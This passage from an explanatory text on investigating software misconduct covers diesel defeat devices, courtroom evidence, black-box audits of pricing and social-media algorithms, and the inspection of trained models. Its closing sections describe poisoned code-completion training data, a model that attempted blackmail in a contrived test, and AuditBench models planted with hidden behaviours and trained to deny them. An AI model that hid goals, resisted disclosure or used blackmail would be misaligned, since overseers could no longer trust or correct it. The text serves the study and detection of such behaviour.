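The Fiat 500X used the same family of Bosch computers, but Contag and colleagues found a timer in it rather than an acoustic condition or test curves. The car traps nitrogen oxides in a catalyst that fills up within minutes, and the engine has to burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clear it. The software had two parallel sets of rules for this, which Bosch's function sheet labels "homologation cycle" (homologation is the official approval of a model for sale) and "real driving".

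The homologation rules could trigger a clearing of the catalyst only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started. After that, only the "real driving" rules applied, and the engine cleared the catalyst less often. The European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds, so it would end about seven minutes before this cutoff.

A timer would normally be weaker evidence than Volkswagen's curves, because engine software measures time for many ordinary reasons. The labels make up for this by showing that whoever wrote them was thinking about the approval test and expected the car to follow different rules afterwards. The need for repeatable test results might explain separate rules, but it would not explain why the catalyst is cleared less often on the road.

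In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, or to run their emission controls only during one. Read literally, this could be true of the 500X, because a timer does not detect tests and the controls worked at the start of every trip, test or not. An investigator who asks a company whether its product "detects tests" may therefore get an accurate but useless answer. A better question is what makes the emission controls less effective, and when.

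### Who wrote it, who set it and who switched it on

Establishing what a piece of code does not establish who wrote it, chose its settings or approved its use, and these may be three people at three companies. Suppose the pharmacy's vendor wrote a program with a "mobility factor", a number that multiplies the price for housebound customers. The vendor sets it to 1.0, which leaves the price unchanged, and suggests 0.9 to give these customers a discount. An analyst at the pharmacy changes it to 1.4, and a manager approves the release. The vendor's programmer wrote the code that overcharges these customers, but may have had better intentions than the analyst or the manager.

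In the diesel cases, Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the engine computer's code. Every function they examined appeared in a document that carried Bosch's copyright notice and named the carmaker as the intended customer. Carmakers then adapted the software to each model by choosing the calibration values, including the curves. The researchers conclude that strong evidence shows Bosch created both devices and Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them.

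This is persuasive evidence of who wrote the code, but not of whose idea it was. The words "customer-specific" suggest that Volkswagen asked for the function, or at least that Bosch built it for Volkswagen's use. The researchers acknowledge that the details of the business relationship are not public. Bosch's engineers may have known more about the function's purpose in Fiat's case than in Volkswagen's. The logic that compared distances with curves was of little use without knowing which curves to enter, and Bosch may or may not have known that. The function sheet for the Fiat contains the word "homologation", so its writer very probably knew that the rules concerned an approval test.

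The carmaker's staff may not have chosen the settings either. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the English judge Cockerill (2026) found that an outside engineering firm may do the final calibration, and that the important decisions can come long before anyone drives the car. One Nissan sold in 2017 had received its approval in 2013, and the company had made some of the underlying design decisions by the end of 2008. An investigator who requests only emails from the year of sale could miss all the relevant ones.

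Volkswagen's Amarok pickup shows that activating the device can be a separate step from including it in the firmware. Six Amarok firmware images from April 2013 contained the device with every pair of curves switched off, and four images from the next month had active pairs. The two sets may have been for different engines or countries, so they don't prove that anyone changed their mind within a month, but somebody chose the values for each release. Volkswagen also issued certificates approving software for use on public roads, which Contag and colleagues used to find release dates and models. An investigator should ask who signed these certificates and what the signatories had seen.

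A criminal trial was needed to identify which of Volkswagen's managers were guilty, because the code alone could not have done so. The trial ended in 2025 with four former managers convicted of fraud (link to earlier coverage in La Télé, *Dieselgate au Royaume-Uni*, 2026).

### Turning a finding into court evidence

Felix Domke, an independent software developer, was one of the researchers behind *How They Did It* and has since analysed the engine software of many more cars. DUH's *Expert Profiles* (2021), from a German environmental group, says he has also worked as an expert for Germany's motor transport authority. Karsten Burger, a physicist and software developer, has been a court-appointed expert on diesel emissions since 2021, according to his speaker profile, CCC's *Karsten Burger*. In December 2025 the two gave a talk on documenting such software in expert reports that will stand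 up in court. Its summary, in *10 years of Dieselgate*, reports that courts eventually accepted the "interesting logic" Domke found as a defeat device more often than not. It describes the difficulty as documenting "software that was never meant to be understood by the public".

One problem is showing that the software is genuine. Contag and colleagues could not be certain that function sheets from enthusiasts' websites were authentic, so they checked that the important functions matched the compiled code. They bought their Fiat firmware from a tuning site, which sold it as an unmodified original. Their main findings agreed with tests by the German authority, which is reasonable support for a research paper. In court, the carmaker's lawyers would ask who had handled the file. An expert would do better to copy the software from the car in dispute, or get it from the manufacturer under a court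 order, and record its hash.

The software examined also has to be the version that was in the car at the relevant time. In the English case that Cockerill decided, the parties examined both the original and the updated software. They agreed on a set of sample cars, restored earlier versions of the software and settings, and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The tests connected the code to what the cars did, which a judge can understand more easily than a diagram.

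An expert also has to separate what the software does from what the law should call it. In evidence to the German parliament, Domke described an engine whose emission controls worked well only near the temperatures, loads and speeds of the European test, and below a certain altitude. Some ordinary trips could meet these conditions, but longer observation on the road showed that they rarely did, even when the driver was deliberately gentle. Domke left open whether this was legally a defeat device. Another expert can check the claim that the controls seldom worked well in normal driving, whereas the carmaker could easily have attacked a legal verdict from a technical expert.

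The English case shows that a technical finding can differ greatly from a legal one. About 1.6 million owners accused many carmakers of using defeat devices, and the trial examined cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. The owners alleged roughly 40 devices, about seven of which allegedly recognised the test. None was the same as Volkswagen's. The experts produced more than 10,000 pages of reports, and the court had extensive access to the software. In July 2026 the court rejected most of the main allegations, even though the rule against defeat devices does not require proof that anyone meant to cheat. Jervis, in *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0*, reports that it found no cheat devices apart from "a couple of small exceptions".

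### When the code is ambiguous

Those carmakers could offer explanations that Volkswagen could not. Many of the disputed functions reduced emission controls in cold weather, at high speed or under heavy load. Recirculated exhaust leaves soot and sticky deposits that can jam a valve, and in some systems moisture can freeze at low temperatures. A line of code that reduces recirculation below 10°C would look the same whether it was written to protect the engine or to save the carmaker money by exploiting a test that takes place in a warm room.

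A condition can have an innocent purpose and still be illegal. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The richer mixture addressed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the legal limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so they did not detect the excess. Contag and colleagues report that the company was fined $11 million and had to recall the cars. An investigator reading the code would find a condition that was true on many ordinary trips but never in an official test, and might well conclude that somebody had designed it to cheat.

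Sometimes the code shows what a carmaker did but not why. Many diesels inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. Carmakers didn't want customers to have to refill the tank between services, and could avoid this by fitting a larger tank, making the engine produce less nitrogen oxide or injecting less fluid. If the software injects less fluid, an investigator can measure how much less. But the parties in the English case disagreed about whether carmakers had done this to make the tank last or for other reasons, such as preventing unused ammonia from escaping through the exhaust.

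Even hand-written code can behave in ways that nobody chose. Cockerill notes that engineers can't choose a setting for every combination of speed, load and weather. They choose values at a limited number of points, and the software calculates the rest by drawing lines between them. If an engine pollutes more at an odd combination of conditions, somebody may have chosen a bad value there, or the combination may lie between two points chosen for other reasons. The investigator should check whether a person entered the harmful value.

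Missing documentation makes such questions harder. Contag and colleagues found no function sheet that described the steering-wheel check, so they had to reconstruct its logic from the compiled code. The summary of Domke's 2016 talk describes parts of the software as "apparently intentionally undocumented". A gap in the documentation is suspicious if the maker documented everything around it, but it means little if enthusiasts never got hold of the right file.

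Even a genuine document may be unclear. Contag and colleagues read Bosch's diagram for the Fiat as requiring several conditions to hold at once before the homologation rules could clear the catalyst, so the timer alone could prevent it. But according to the text beside the diagram, any one of four conditions, including the timer, is enough. If so, the homologation rules might still clear the catalyst after 1,600 seconds. The German authority's test results support the researchers' reading, but an expert witness would need to read the compiled code to resolve the conflict.

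The amount of material is also a problem. The diagram of Volkswagen's acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page function sheet, and Fiat's function sheet has 12,547 pages. An engine computer can have tens of thousands of adjustable values. Investigators rarely read all of this. They start with a suspicious behaviour and work backwards to the code that produces it, as the researchers in the Newag case did by comparing working trains with disabled ones. This saves a great deal of time, but it finds only misconduct that somebody already suspects.

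Deliberate disguise makes the search harder still. CurveDiff searches for pairs of curves within one function at a time. It would miss a comparison spread across several functions or one that used speed or engine force instead of distance. It would also miss a simple timer like Fiat's. A careful programmer might also make a harmful function look like a mistake, so that anyone who found it would blame incompetence. Proof that someone hid a function on purpose is strong evidence that they knew it was wrong. A disguise that passes for an ordinary bug provides no such evidence, because code like that is about as likely to appear in an honest program as in a dishonest one.

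### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves harmfully. This follows from a proof that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, rather than how it is written. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem states that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

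Let φₚ be the function that program *p* computes, which is undefined on any input for which *p* runs forever. Let *C* be any set that contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Then no algorithm can decide, for every *p*, whether φₚ belongs to *C*.

The proof relies on an earlier result. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Now suppose somebody had a perfect checker for defeat devices:

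1. Take any program Q, and write engine software that first runs Q and does nothing else until Q finishes. If Q finishes, the software then behaves exactly like Volkswagen's.
2. If Q runs forever, the engine software never gives a command, so it never weakens the emission controls. If Q finishes, it does weaken them.
3. The checker would therefore report a defeat device exactly when Q finishes, and anyone could use it to solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

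The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and an expert witness has to analyse just one. Many individual programs are easy to analyse, and the theorem doesn't prevent someone from proving that a particular car uses worse settings once it has left every pair of curves. It also doesn't rule out tools that sometimes answer "don't know", raise false alarms or miss things, as every practical tool does.

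The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the code's text. A tool can check whether a program looks up two curves and compares both results with the same value, because that depends on how the code is written. CurveDiff gets around the theorem this way, but it finds only devices written in the pattern it searches for.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no engine computer has. With fixed memory, someone could in principle check every state the computer can be in. But one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could check them all one by one.

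A company might still tell a court that mathematicians have proved it impossible to verify software, but that doesn't answer an expert who has found a defeat device in the company's own code and can point to the curves. The argument is a fair reply to a regulator who wants a guarantee that no car anywhere contains such a device.

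## Testing the system from outside

An investigator who cannot get a program's code, or is still waiting for it, can give the program inputs and record the outputs. The obvious first step is to enter the housebound customer's order again. If the program still charges $35 for insulin, that supports the complaint, but a price of $25 tells the investigator little, because the program may have changed since January.

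Investigators can collect more cases in several ways. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of public algorithms. Some researchers query a system automatically, some run fake accounts known as *sock puppets*, and others recruit real users. A fake account can affect strangers, for example by ordering a taxi that nobody takes.

### Changing one input at a time

In a *paired test*, the investigator submits two cases that differ in one respect. Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's program lowers the scores of applicants from the north of a city. The regulator invents 200 loan applicants and submits each one twice, once with a northern address and once with a southern one, keeping income, debts and everything else the same.

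| Bank's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved both applications | 120 |
| Refused both applications | 50 |
| Approved only the southern address | 26 |
| Approved only the northern address | 4 |

The bank approved 73 percent of the southern applications and 62 percent of the northern ones. Its answers differed in 30 pairs, and 26 of those favoured the south. If the differences were due to chance, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either address, and the probability of 26 or more favouring the south would be about 1 in 34,000.

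The regulator should also submit some applications twice without changing anything, to check whether the bank's program gives the same answer each time. If the program always does, and nobody altered it between submissions, a single pair of applications that differ only in address but get different answers proves that the address decided that case. The other pairs show how often the address matters.

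The regulator could instead compare real applicants who have similar incomes and debts but live in different districts. This avoids fake applications, but two real people never match in every respect, so the bank can attribute the result to a difference nobody recorded.

Repeating the paired test for each input roughly ranks the inputs by influence. If halving an applicant's income changes the decision in 90 of the 200 cases, changing the address does so in 30, and changing marital status does so in two, income ranks first. But the ranking depends on the size of each change. A 5 percent cut in income might alter only ten decisions, which would put the address first. Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. If the program penalises northerners only when they are self-employed, and few of the invented applicants are self-employed, the address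 will look almost irrelevant.

### Checking a stated rule or searching for an unknown one

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguish two kinds of audit and name them after a police constable and a detective. A *Bobby* audit checks whether a system obeys one precise rule. A *Sherlock* audit is an open-ended attempt to work out how the system behaves.

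Their example is a website that lists flights. If the site claims to put the cheapest first, an auditor can write the claim as a rule:

if flight A appears above flight B, then cost(A) ≤ cost(B)

If a travel site claims to sort flights by price, a single flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. If the site claims only to sort by "relevance", there is no specific rule to check, so the auditor has to collect many lists and look for whatever explains the order, such as price, duration or airline. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, once favoured the airline's own flights by putting competitors' flights on the second page.

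A Bobby audit can help establish intent. If a firm has publicly promised a particular ranking and the system does something else, the investigator can ask who wrote the promise and whether that person knew it was false. But many harms can't be written as a rule. A program can check whether a site shows advertisements to children under nine, but a person has to judge whether a video is too shocking for them.

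A Sherlock audit usually relies on a *substitute model*, a copy that the auditor trains to imitate the original:

1. The auditor sends the system many inputs and records the outputs.
2. The auditor trains a model to predict those outputs from the inputs.
3. The auditor tries new inputs, adds the answers to the training data and trains the model again.
4. Once the copy predicts well, the auditor studies it in place of the original.

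Researchers studying Uber used several phones to collect prices and waiting times, then fitted three simple formulas to predict how much the company would raise fares in the next five minutes. A method called LIME approximates a system's behaviour around a single decision. It makes small changes to one applicant's details, records how the system's answers change, and fits a simple formula that holds only for similar applicants.

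Testing a copy of a program shows how the copy behaves, and the original may behave differently. Suppose the copy agrees with the bank's program on 99 percent of applications. If the bank treats one applicant in 200 unfairly, all of those cases could fall within the 1 percent that the copy gets wrong. The auditor should therefore check whether the original shows the same suspicious behaviour before reporting it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators still lack a principled way to state how uncertain such findings are.

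This difference affects how much weight an audit carries in court. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing about French civil law, expect a judge to treat a Bobby result like evidence that someone found by hand, because a person can repeat the search. They knew of no court that had decided what a substitute model proves. But Bobby audits carry a legal risk because they often use real people's data. If an auditor tests a recruitment system with résumés found online, a judge may refuse to consider the results.

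### How many tests are enough

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, and an investigator tests cases at random. One test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, this probability has to be 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

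Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. Detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 tests.

By the same formula, an investigator who finds no violations in N random tests can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. Le Merrer and colleagues say that such a result typically means an observed rate below 1/N. That is correct, but it is easy to mistake the observed rate for the true rate. A behaviour whose true rate is exactly 1/N will go undetected in N random tests about 37 percent of the time.

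The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that an outside auditor seldom knows exactly who uses a platform. Suppose 2 percent of the pharmacy's customers are housebound, but only 0.1 percent of the regulator's invented customers are. The regulator would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of including a housebound customer, compared with about 150 if the sample were realistic. A regulator that already suspects the pharmacy of overcharging housebound people should create test customers who are housebound.

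The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's software kept its emission controls working whenever a drive matched an official test, so *p* was zero in the laboratory, and even 30,000 tests there would have found nothing. The Newag train that locked itself every 21 November would also have passed any number of tests in June, although it wasn't checking for a test. In such cases, the investigator has to change the conditions, by driving the car on a road or moving the train's clock forward.

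### When a firm can spot the auditor

An online firm may be able to recognise a test without clever software, because regulators often announce their audits or use a special access channel. The firm can then give regulators different answers from those it gives customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses a platform that shows users one model and the auditor another. To detect this, the auditor needs some prior knowledge of what the answers should look like.

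Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few answers a firm has to falsify. The minimum is:

false answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose a regulator submits 400 loan applications to a bank, 200 from each of two groups, and permits a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The bank's true gap is 6 points. Turning one refusal into an approval in the group with the lower rate raises that rate by half a point, so the bank can pass by changing two answers.

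The regulator can include check questions, whose true answers it already knows because somebody asked them through an ordinary customer's account. If the firm falsifies *m* of its *n* answers and can't recognise any of the *k* check questions, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 check questions, the regulator has about a 10 percent chance of catching the bank that changed two answers. If the bank had to change 20 answers to hide a larger gap, the chance would be 64 percent.

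Godinot and colleagues propose making small cheats harder. The firm must answer a much longer list of questions, and the regulator uses only some of the answers. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the regulator collect those answers without revealing which ones it took. The firm then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes a check question more likely to expose it. This works only if the regulator can make the firm take part and the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the platform. Cryptography can prove that such an auditor calculated correctly, but not that the inputs were the system's real answers.

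Proof that a firm gives auditors different answers than it gives other users is usually better evidence of intent than the gap the firm was hiding. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as the auditors' channel running an older version of the system. To check for this, the investigator should ask the same questions through both channels at the same time and see whether the differences consistently help the firm.

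A firm can also game an audit without giving false answers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database of its advertisements called the Ad Library. Japanese regulators were searching it to see how well the company dealt with scams. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters, Meta's staff identified the search terms that Japanese users of the library relied on most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Within a few months, a memo recorded four days in a row without any. Meta's spokesman said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

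The spokesman had a point, because the advertisements were gone, but the searches were no longer a fair sample of the scams that remained. Regulators could not have discovered this by searching, since the results would have improved in the same way if Meta had removed scams everywhere. The evidence of purpose comes from the documents, in which staff wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

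### Two programs with the same outputs

Even when a firm answers honestly, its system's behaviour may fit more than one purpose. Suppose two pharmacies sell insulin at a list price of $25 but charge $35 if the customer wants it delivered. The first uses this line:

`if home_delivery: price = list_price + 10`

The second uses this one:

`if home_delivery: price = list_price * 1.4`

The first pharmacy's programmer wanted to cover the $10 cost of a refrigerated courier, while the second's wanted to charge more to people who can't leave home. Someone who tests only insulin will get the same results from both. Testing a medicine with a list price of $50 would distinguish the two formulas, because the first pharmacy would charge $60 and the second $70.

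That test reveals the formula but not the aim. The second programmer could have exploited the same customers by adding $10. The two programs would then give the same output for every possible input, so no number of tests could tell them apart. The behaviour would be equally probable under either aim, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Evidence from outside the program might still reveal the aim. For example, if the courier's invoices show a charge of $3 per parcel, the first pharmacy's explanation looks doubtful.

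### Grocery prices on Instacart

An audit of Instacart, an American grocery-delivery platform, ran into this problem. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time and send in screenshots of the prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. Most shoppers chose pickup so that delivery costs would not affect the prices. In one test, the shoppers all sat in the same room, so their location could not explain any differences. The results looked the same as in the tests by video call.

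Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable data. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. The highest price for those items was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

At one Target, nearly all shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. An accident such as a slow update would be unlikely to sort people so neatly. Instacart confirmed that it had been testing prices, but said it assigned customers to groups at random and used no personal or demographic data.

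The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance, as random assignment would produce. But 193 volunteers spread over five stores are too few to rule out a small effect, and the researchers could not test traits they had not asked about. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the study did not establish that personal data caused the differences in price.

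The tests also could not establish the purpose of the price differences or who had chosen them. The companies' own statements were better evidence. On its website, Instacart told retailers that its pricing software could raise their sales and that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". This shows that Instacart meant to vary prices without telling customers, but not that it meant to overcharge a particular kind of person. Instacart also said that retailers control their prices on the platform. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then admitted that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge.

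Some of the behaviour remains unexplained. Every shopper at one Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Somebody may have wanted to mislead customers about the discount or to test whether a bigger discount sells more ketchup, and could easily have wanted both.

The audit did help open the system to scrutiny. Instacart stopped offering the price tests to retailers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded details of the pricing software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). In October 2026 the commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices.

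### Political posts on X

Paired tests are harder on a social network, because what users see depends on what they did before. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model operate fake accounts on X in November 2024, just after the American presidential election. They invented 14 personalities and planned 80 accounts for each. All 80 followed the same instructions, but the researchers changed the apparent age of 20 accounts, the gender of 20 and the location of 20, and left the other 20 unchanged. Any systematic difference between these groups should therefore come from how X responded to the profile.

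Each account received both the feed that X's algorithm selects and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts it followed. On average, right-leaning posts were 23 percent more common in the algorithmic feed and toxic posts were 39 percent more common, while there was no clear change in left-leaning posts. For left-leaning accounts, the algorithmic feed contained 80 percent more toxic posts, but for right-leaning accounts there was no significant increase.

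Changing an account's age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. But for individual personalities, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The same change seems to have pushed the feed in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancelled out. An audit that looked only at averages could therefore miss discrimination against a small group. This is another reason for caution about Instacart.

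The comparison between feeds does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the algorithmic feed also draws on a wider choice of posts, including some from accounts that the user does not follow. The accounts were also new, and the comparison covered the weeks after an election, which are not typical.

These results are relevant to French prosecutors' suspicion that X's algorithm was biased, but they don't show that anyone at X wanted to promote right-leaning posts. Somebody may have raised the ranking of such posts on purpose. But an algorithm trained to maximise likes and replies might have done the same without any such instruction, if those posts attracted more of both after a Republican victory. Morosini and colleagues note that patterns like these often emerge from a system's objective and cannot be read in its source code. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the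 trained model and the records of how the company built it.

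## Examining a trained model

An investigator who obtained X's ranking model could record the numbers it calculates on the way to a result, change those numbers, or compare the model with an earlier version, in addition to submitting posts and observing the results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that researchers usually design such techniques to explain models in general, not to reconstruct a past incident from evidence that an opponent will challenge. The techniques also examine the model rather than the people who made it, so none can establish design intent directly.

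### What the main methods can find

Suppose the pharmacy replaced its pricing formula with a language model that reads each customer's file and writes a price. As the model reads, each layer passes the next layer a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which mean nothing to a person.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the list as a sum of a few recognisable parts. It is a second model, which researchers train to rebuild each list of activations, *h*, from a large dictionary of patterns called features:

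h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature and each *a* is the amount of it in *h*. Training reduces this quantity:

(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + …)

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the pharmacy's model, one feature might respond to files that mention carers, wheelchairs and home deliveries.

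A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents while it works, which is very different from what the developer intended. A model that processes a housebound customer's file may well represent the fact that she is housebound, whether or not it uses that fact to set the price. If it does use that fact, the pharmacy's staff may never have known.

*Steering* tests whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its output. Researchers add or subtract the pattern while the model is running. If subtracting the housebound feature lowers the price of insulin from $35 to $25, the feature was helping to raise it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered a model that was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Shifting its activations from rabbits towards mice could make it choose "mouse" or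 "house" instead, but this worked only about half the time, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Even when steering succeeds, it identifies a cause inside the model but doesn't show why training put it there.

Comparing two versions of a model brings an investigator closer to a human decision. Developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular job. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what the fine-tuning changed, and comparing activations on the same inputs often makes the change easier to interpret. If the housebound feature began to affect prices only after a round of training in December, the investigator can ask who ordered that round and chose its data.

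Training can change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after other researchers fine-tuned it on deliberately insecure code. An investigator who compared the model before and after fine-tuning might conclude that somebody had trained it to be malicious in general, when they had only trained it to write insecure code.

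### Tracing a behaviour to the training data

*Training-data attribution* looks for the examples that taught a model to behave as it does. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, developed a tool for this called CodeTracer, for models that complete a programmer's code. They imagine an attacker who plants insecure examples in public code, knowing that a company may later train on it. In most of their tests, they hid 20 such examples among 80,000 harmless ones. Once somebody reports an insecure suggestion, the tool works in three steps:

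1. A language model describes the unsafe logic in the suggestion, ignoring details such as variable names.
2. A search picks out the 500 training examples that most resemble the unsafe code.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

CodeTracer missed at most about 3 percent of the planted examples in the main tests. When the researchers removed the examples it had flagged, the attack succeeded no more than 3 percent of the time, which is good evidence that those examples had caused the problem. In one test, it also wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 harmless examples, an error rate that Gao and colleagues round to zero. But that test had only 20 planted examples, so about two-thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. Someone would need to check each flagged example before accusing its author.

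This kind of tracing can help clear a developer, because a planted file from a stranger's public repository suggests sabotage. If the file came from the developer's own staff, the investigator will want to know who wrote it and why. Tracing requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

Some behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. These traits came largely from training Gemini on answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of questions, deleting the questions and their answers did not remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer the same questions did. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples carry the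 traits, or what in those examples carries them. In such a case, the relevant human decision may be the choice of teacher, and whoever chose it may not have known that it had the trait.

### AuditBench

Researchers test these methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator can find it. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Bricken, Wang and colleagues then gave AI agents the same task, and report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. However, the test is narrow because it covers only one model with one hidden objective.

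*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. All the models in the main test are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

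The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour in evaluations.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, the models trained on transcripts confessed to their behaviour on about 9 percent of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51 percent. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess. They collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1 and 2 percent.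 With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession, the researchers produced 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Each configuration had 16 attempts at each model, or 896 in all.

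| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing from opening words chosen for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

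The three best tools work without examining the model's internals. For example, when the agent made the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated such users with how it treated others, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

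### Why internal tools helped with some models only

Internal tools helped most with the models trained first on documents and then to imitate the rewritten answers. On these models, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On the models trained on transcripts, they gave almost no gain, averaging 34.4 percent compared with 33.5 percent for chat alone. On the models trained with KTO, the internal tools did worse than chat by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

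One likely reason is that documents describe the behaviour in words, whereas transcripts only demonstrate it and so leave fewer words about it to find. A model that has read thousands of reports about its own hostility to AI regulation may represent that subject even when the conversation is about something else. In one such model, chat alone revealed this hostility once in 16 attempts, while an agent with a sparse autoencoder found it eight times, after noticing features about regulation and AI governance.

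The agent also used its tools badly. One planted behaviour was to write programs that memorise the answers to their tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming puzzles, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed their significance. Steering towards honesty was misleading, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. An investigator should be very careful with any admission a model produces while somebody is altering its activations.

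Some of these failures may reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 more than those of the tools, since a stronger investigator might have understood the evidence. In other respects the test was easier than a real case. The agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, and everyone running the test knew the right answer. A court has no known answer to check against, and would not accept ten accusations just because one is probably true.

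AuditBench also cannot measure how well anyone infers design intent. It includes only behaviours that were planted on purpose, so any behaviour correctly identified was an intended one. If a developer had produced the same flattery by accident, the same tools might have found it in the same way.

### Stronger results since

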